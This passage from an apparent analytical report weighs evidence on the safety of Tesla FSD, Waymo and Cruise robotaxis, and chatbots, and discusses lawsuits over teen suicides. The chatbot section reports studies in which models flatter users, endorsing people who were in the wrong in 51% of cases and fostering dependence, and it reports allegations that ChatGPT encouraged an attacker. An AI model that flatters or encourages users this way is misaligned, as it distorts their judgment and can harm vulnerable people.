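Other differences in roads or drivers could eliminate the remaining safety advantage, or the true corrections could be smaller than these. Tesla seems to have moved toward a more modest claim. In July 2026 it said FSD was twice as safe as manual driving, according to *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post by Basenor, which sells car accessories. Even that comparison could be skewed if people who pay for FSD are more careful drivers, or if they switch it off when the driving gets difficult.

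The company's European evidence includes more tightly controlled tests. Tesla's *Article 39* page, about its application to use FSD in Europe, describes 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight countries with no collision due to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such collisions is one in about 264,000 miles, which is two and a half times the rate of major collisions that Tesla gives for the average American. The test is therefore too short to show that FSD is better than an ordinary driver at avoiding serious crashes. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 staged encounters with situations such as traffic lights and roundabouts, with no safety-critical event. That is stronger evidence, but only about the situations Tesla chose to test.

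### Fatal crashes with the system "engaged"

Tesla continues to report fatal crashes to NHTSA. On 22 August 2026 a Model Y crossed the median of a road in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming car, killing that car's driver. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla gave the status of its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further filings of the same kind. NHTSA is also investigating a crash in Texas in June, in which a Model 3 ran into a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (*NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, TechSpot,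 2026).

The software may or may not have caused a crash in which it was "engaged". Within NHTSA's 30-second window, the driver may have grabbed the wheel, pressed the accelerator or fallen ill, but may also have lost control while trying to correct the software's mistake. The car's logs could often show which of these happened, but Tesla redacts even whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD.

Because of the same gap, no one outside the company can calculate a death rate for FSD. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, 4.4 billion miles of average driving would involve about 48 deaths. Comparing FSD with that figure would require a complete count of deaths with FSD on, separate from Autopilot, and an adjustment for differences in cars and roads.

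### What can be inferred about FSD's crash rate

Tesla's figures support the conclusion that FSD with a supervising driver does not have several times the average driver's rate of serious crashes. For the rate to be that high, Tesla would have had to miss the great majority of those crashes, and nothing in NHTSA's findings suggests a gap that large. The figures cannot show whether a given driver is safer with FSD than without it in the same car. They are also almost no guide to how FSD would perform unsupervised, because they leave out every crash that a human prevented. Former Tesla staff who labelled its videos described cars that nearly hit children, according to the Office of Senator Markey. Those workers may have seen an unusually bad selection of clips, so their accounts can't be used to estimate a rate, but Tesla's crash statistics don't include such near misses.

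Tesla could answer the question with an A/B test. It already gives some owners free trials of FSD, and it could choose them at random from owners who don't have the feature. The groups with and without the trial would then have similar drivers, cars and roads. Tesla would count every crash in both groups, whether FSD was on or off, so the length of the window before impact would no longer matter. Serious crashes are rare, so the test would have to be large. At one serious crash per 2 million miles, each group would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles for a good chance of detecting a 20% difference, and more if owners with the trial used FSD for only part of their driving. With a fleet of about 3 million cars, Tesla could reach that distance within months.

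## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, so its crash record measures the software much more directly than Tesla's figures for supervised driving do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the best-documented record because it publishes its mileage. It also introduced its service in stages, so readers can check how much the company knew at each stage.

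### Waymo's stages

Waymo normally enters a new area with trained operators at the wheel. It then carries its own employees with nobody in the driver's seat, admits some members of the public within a limited area, and later expands the service. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurers' research group IIHS, dates the public launches to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

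Before the Phoenix launch, there was good evidence about minor crashes but little about serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators aboard and includes both real and simulated collisions. That was enough distance to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers in Phoenix have about one serious-injury crash every 10 million miles, so an average driver would probably have driven 6.1 million miles without one.

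Waymo relied on tests of particular situations to assess rarer dangers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company wanted to compare its cars with a "nominal safe driver" in those situations, because an average that includes people driving at their worst would set too low a standard. Waymo now also assembles a safety case before it releases a new configuration.

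These steps count as validation before release for minor crashes and for the situations Waymo tested. Waymo could measure its rate of serious crashes only after the public began riding. Operating in limited areas kept exposure low while it gathered that evidence, but the first passengers and other road users were still part of the test.

### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The ranges show the effect of chance alone. They treat the human figures as exact, which makes little difference because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

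| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Human crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

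Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but many human drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore assumes, based on a federal estimate, that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 696 crashes and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment in the other two rows.

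Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's figure counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed human-driven vehicles. Counting human crashes instead would almost halve the human rate and make people look safer relative to Waymo than they are.

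The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169 expected. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, which includes crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates vary by city. Waymo's rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 injury crashes per million miles in every city, while the human rate ranges from about 2 in Phoenix to almost 7 in San Francisco, a variation that a single national benchmark would not have shown.

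### What the data say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Average US drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. That distance is just short of what Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test with no deaths.

The serious-injury row includes fatal crashes, so at most three of Waymo's crashes on these streets were fatal, apart from any whose police report the company could not obtain. That limit is too high to show an improvement on human drivers.

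A large fall in deaths is still likely if fatal crashes have declined roughly as much as serious ones. Waymo also reports that when it simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those simulations replay crashes that humans had, so they cannot include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

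### Published studies and an outside check

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, covering 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In the second, covering 56.7 million miles, they divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. The estimate for injury crashes has hardly changed since the first paper, although mileage has grown 38-fold.

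Insurance claims offer a different measure because people file liability claims against the party they hold responsible. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on studies of these claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison answers the objection that new cars are being compared with old ones, which counts heavily against Tesla's figures.

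IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. With only 64 crashes, the 68% reduction could range from roughly 59% to 75% due to chance alone. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

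The agreement on injury crashes is reassuring because IIHS did not simply accept Waymo's classification of crashes. However, it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, which nobody outside the company measures.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose how to calculate the reduction in injury crashes and has an interest in the result. But it publishes its mileage by area and the identifying number of each crash report, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. Leaving out an injury crash would also break federal reporting rules. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction would still be about 80%.

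The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink, but its cars' rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

Some of Waymo's cars travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. But air bags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in air bag crashes is also 82%. Waymo lacks good data to adjust for time of day. Analysts also note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore don't carry over to snow, country lanes or a city the company has not prepared for.

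Waymo's crash data cannot show how often its cars cause harm without a collision, or how serious that harm is. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). The comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary Waymo, but not harm to a patient whose treatment is delayed.

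Waymo's average also combines results from every software version it has used. A release that was dangerous in one kind of situation for two months would barely change an average built up over years, particularly if it had not yet caused a crash.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026). It had been carrying employees on Phoenix freeways since January 2024.

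According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first known entries into construction zones came five months after the public launch. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. A company committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Their software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

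Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided on a recall. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo could act this fast because it owns the cars and can withdraw them from a road. Tesla, by contrast, began work on its FSD visibility update seven months after the first fatal crash.

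Waymo's correction was fast, but it did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Between 1 October and 6 November, they drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall filing described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

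Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, that date would place the incident before the update, so it would not be evidence against the update. The filing is probably the better source, since Waymo prepared it and its later date reflects worse on the company.

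California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

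On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only finished remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers and other people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, briefly lost its clear view of the officer, and was in a collision. Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix that fault on 6 November.

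The filings list at least 24 entries into construction zones or closed lanes in about seven months. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the later 11. These entries do not contradict the 82% reduction, because that comparison covers only surface streets and would have excluded even a road worker's death in one of these incidents. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

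The entries also came in clusters, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days in about six months of public freeway service, a rate of about one such day every two months. At that rate, even if the June remedy had done nothing, there was about a one in five chance of no entries in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways in June and the start of October. A summer without entries would therefore have been weak evidence that the remedy worked.

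Companies can foresee freeway roadworks without putting their cars into wide public use. Highway departments plan many closures in advance, and engineers can test cars with cones on a closed course. Waymo may have run such tests and found no fault, because the Bay Area entries involved a conflict between two hazards that a simple test would miss. The company has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether its tests omitted this kind of conflict or covered it badly.

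### Why the vehicle counts differ

Reports on Waymo's recalls give several fleet sizes. The filings count different groups of vehicles on different dates:

| Action | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation system, with software released from August to early November 2025 |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |
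| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation system, able to drive on freeways |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles whose school-bus remedy NHTSA is reviewing |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

Each figure covers all vehicles with the software in question, however few of them malfunctioned. Much of the increase probably reflects a growing fleet. That may also be why the June count, which covers one generation, exceeds the May count, which covers two. The filings give no reason for this, or for why the school-bus query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the original recall. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, notes a press report that gives 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls. That is the June figure, probably repeated by mistake.

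### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off to make room.

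Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company tested a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The cars already had the rule about making way for buses, but a change to another part of the software made that rule dangerous. Miles driven on the older version were therefore weak evidence of the new version's safety.

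Waymo's software update did not fully stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

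The update may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. If the faulty software caused 10 incidents a month and the update prevented 80% of them, there would be 20 incidents before the update and about 24 in the following year. NHTSA needs the miles driven, or preferably the number of stopped buses the cars met, to work out how much the update achieved.

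### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also tested its cars with safety drivers first, then gave rides to employees, and then opened a limited night service to the public. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

The available data suggest that Cruise's cars crashed much more often than Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco. Over about a million driverless miles, Waymo had a lower crash rate than human drivers working for Uber. Over about 750,000 driverless miles, Cruise had a significantly higher rate than those drivers, at around 60 crashes per million miles. These counts include very minor crashes, and the distances are too short to show much about the risk of serious injury.

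On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but Cruise had not adequately prepared its software for a pedestrian trapped under the car, a situation engineers could have staged with a dummy.

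Cruise's reporting of the crash damaged the company as much as the fault itself. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

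Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Early release relies on regulators and companies learning from failures, which they cannot do if the company leaves the most important fact out of its report.

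### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it put an employee in the driver's seat. In January 2026, it began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

With a monitor aboard, the crash rate again reflects the software and the person together. In October 2025 Tesla told investors that its Austin cars had driven more than 250,000 miles, and in roughly the same period it had reported seven crashes to NHTSA. That is 28 crashes per million miles, but with only seven crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 58. Most of that range is worse than Waymo's early rate in San Francisco, and its top is close to Cruise's. But the cities, the years and the rules for reporting minor crashes all differed, and neither rival's driverless cars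 carried a monitor.

These figures cover the service's first months, and it has grown a great deal since. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles, and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency opened a review in October, but only to decide whether to grant the petition.

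Speeding in school zones is another hazard that may not show up in an average crash rate, because most children cross safely even when a car is going too fast. Tesla could determine whether its cars speed there without waiting for crashes, by comparing their recorded speeds with the posted limits.

### Why this is not a test of caution against speed

Waymo, Cruise and Tesla differ in too many ways for the difference in their results to be credited to Waymo's greater caution. Waymo had been developing its system since 2009, and it uses laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also served different places at different times, and only Waymo has driven far enough for a precise estimate of its rate of injury crashes.

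An orderly rollout may be a result of good software as much as a cause of it, because a company whose cars rarely crash can keep expanding in careful steps without losing its permits or its investors' patience. The order of the steps also did not distinguish the companies, since Cruise followed much the same sequence as Waymo.

A controlled comparison would use the same cars and software in similar districts, randomly choosing which got the service early and which got it only after further testing. No company has done this. The closest available comparison is between Waymo's records on city streets and on freeways, which is imperfect because freeways are faster and Waymo has published no crash rate for them. Waymo's gradual approach preceded a very good record on city streets, but almost two years of employee rides on freeways before the public launch did not prevent the construction-zone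 entries there.

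## Chatbots and companion apps

Psychological harm from a chatbot can build up over months and look like satisfaction in the company's usage data. That makes it harder to count than Waymo's crashes, which each happen at a particular time and place. Those at greatest risk include people who are already isolated, suicidal or losing touch with reality.

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer an artificial friend or partner, but most people who confide in AI use a general chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

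### What flattery does to people's judgment

The strongest evidence about sycophancy comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to a flattering or a franker model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post selected, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models' responses nevertheless endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

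Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Neither making the model sound less human nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effects.

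Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. An A/B test of user preference alone would therefore have favored the model that worsened users' judgment. OpenAI relied on this kind of approval when it launched its April 2025 update.

The experiments measured what people intended just after one conversation, not whether they later apologised, and the conflicts were fairly mild. The results therefore can't establish how often flattery leads to a serious injury, but they show that a developer can detect an effect on users' judgment with 800 volunteers, without releasing the model to the public.

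### Four weeks of daily conversation

In a longer study, Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

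In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was four points. But people with the warm versions felt more attached. They reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, which also occurs in some addictions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

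A company that tested these models for one day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold and seen little of the growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that it rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

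The trial didn't randomise how long people spent with ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were getting lonelier may have used it more. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups. The chatbot could have caused this, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could also explain it, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison. People who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, though the difference faded among heavy users.

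Fang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped to prevent suicide. These findings are compatible with the month-long trials, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The trials recruited broad samples of adults, and a companion chatbot might do more for the few who have nobody else to talk to.

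A trial with 2,028 people can miss rare, severe harm. If daily use seriously harmed one person in 10,000, there would be an 82% chance that the trial included no such case.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Companies can look for rarer cases because they hold the records of every conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent was still 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week.

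These figures estimate how many people might need a good answer from ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many of these people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Small errors can also change the figures a lot. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of an estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

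The same post breaks down the 65–80% fall in unsatisfactory answers that OpenAI reported for its October 2025 update. The company measured the change in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Satisfactory answers in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
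| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI's software graded the automated test, which consisted of deliberately difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers for the clinicians' column. They were outside practitioners, but they belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some of its members had also helped write ideal answers. OpenAI doesn't say who or what did the grading for the column on real use.

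The clinicians found the smallest improvement in all three subjects. They compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous. The clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a good answer. They reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people each labelled half the answers bad at random.

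All three columns describe ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI did not report whether the people who received better answers felt better, sought help or came to less harm.

### Outside tests of chatbots for teenagers

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates products for families, has repeatedly had adults pose as teenagers to test chatbots. In November 2025 it reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). In January 2026 it judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 (Common Sense Media, 2026). It has also warned against AI toy companions.

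Its most detailed test concerns a set of protections that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT's answers to those 201 changed as follows:

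| The answer mentioned | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers and could easily be chance. About 20 fewer answers named a hotline, which is harder to dismiss as chance. That drop was steepest for depression, from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline in 88% of answers before the launch and 77% after it. Before the launch, virtually all its answers to these prompts also asked a question, such as whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did.

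Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", its worst rating, but its testers found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm and that it refused requests for sexual role-play. The clinical reviewers thought much of what it wrote in a crisis was sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the differences between the tests before and after the launch.

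The alerts for parents did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less. If only six had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts would still be consistent with a system that alerts parents up to 39% of the time.

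OpenAI also announced protections before they were available. Its August announcement included alerts about eating disorders, which did not start until 10 September. In one test, a supposed teenager was describing symptoms of psychosis when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two answers the user preferred, as feedback on a new version. A company that collects preferences this way can end up counting the choices of someone in crisis as evidence about which version is better.

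A few testers found these faults within weeks, so OpenAI could have found them before the launch. It has published no safety data for the individual features, so it may have known about the faults and accepted them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts of individual deaths, but they are weak evidence of what caused those deaths, because each side chooses what to present and courts have not yet tested most of it.

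In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had formed an intense emotional relationship with one of the app's chatbots. Her lawyers argued that Character.AI had released the app with few, if any, ways to protect him or to tell an adult about the conversations, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

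Character.AI responded mainly with legal arguments. In filings quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability law does not cover a service like its app. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the court let the case proceed and treated the app as a product at that early stage. The ruling determined which claims Garcia could pursue but did not decide whether they were true.

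On 7 January 2026, before the case went to trial, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The judge dismissed it and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC17 News. The public therefore learned little from the case about what Character.AI had tested. By the time it agreed to settle, the company had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

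### Raine v. OpenAI

In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. People suing over GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, also cite its compressed testing schedule, though those tests probably did not measure how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over months.

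OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both statements could be true and ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still make things worse in other messages, and a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be the most affected by a bad response.

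OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the improved default model in October, automatic age estimation in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens in August. The Raine case is still pending. A San Francisco court began handling it together with 11 others in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In July the judge was still planning how to proceed, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

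### More than 50 lawsuits and eight states

OpenAI faced about two dozen lawsuits of this kind in July 2026 and more than 50 by early September. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 of the new suits came from survivors of a February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families had already filed seven over the same attack, so the number of lawsuits grew faster than the number of separate incidents.

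The survivors allege that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had noticed her conversations about mass violence and debated whether to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Harrison Dupré cites. The company closed her account instead, but she opened another, so the correction did not remove the danger.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, and some also want limits on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*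 (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same lawyers, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The states also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing. The company responded by pointing to its protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split between several chats.

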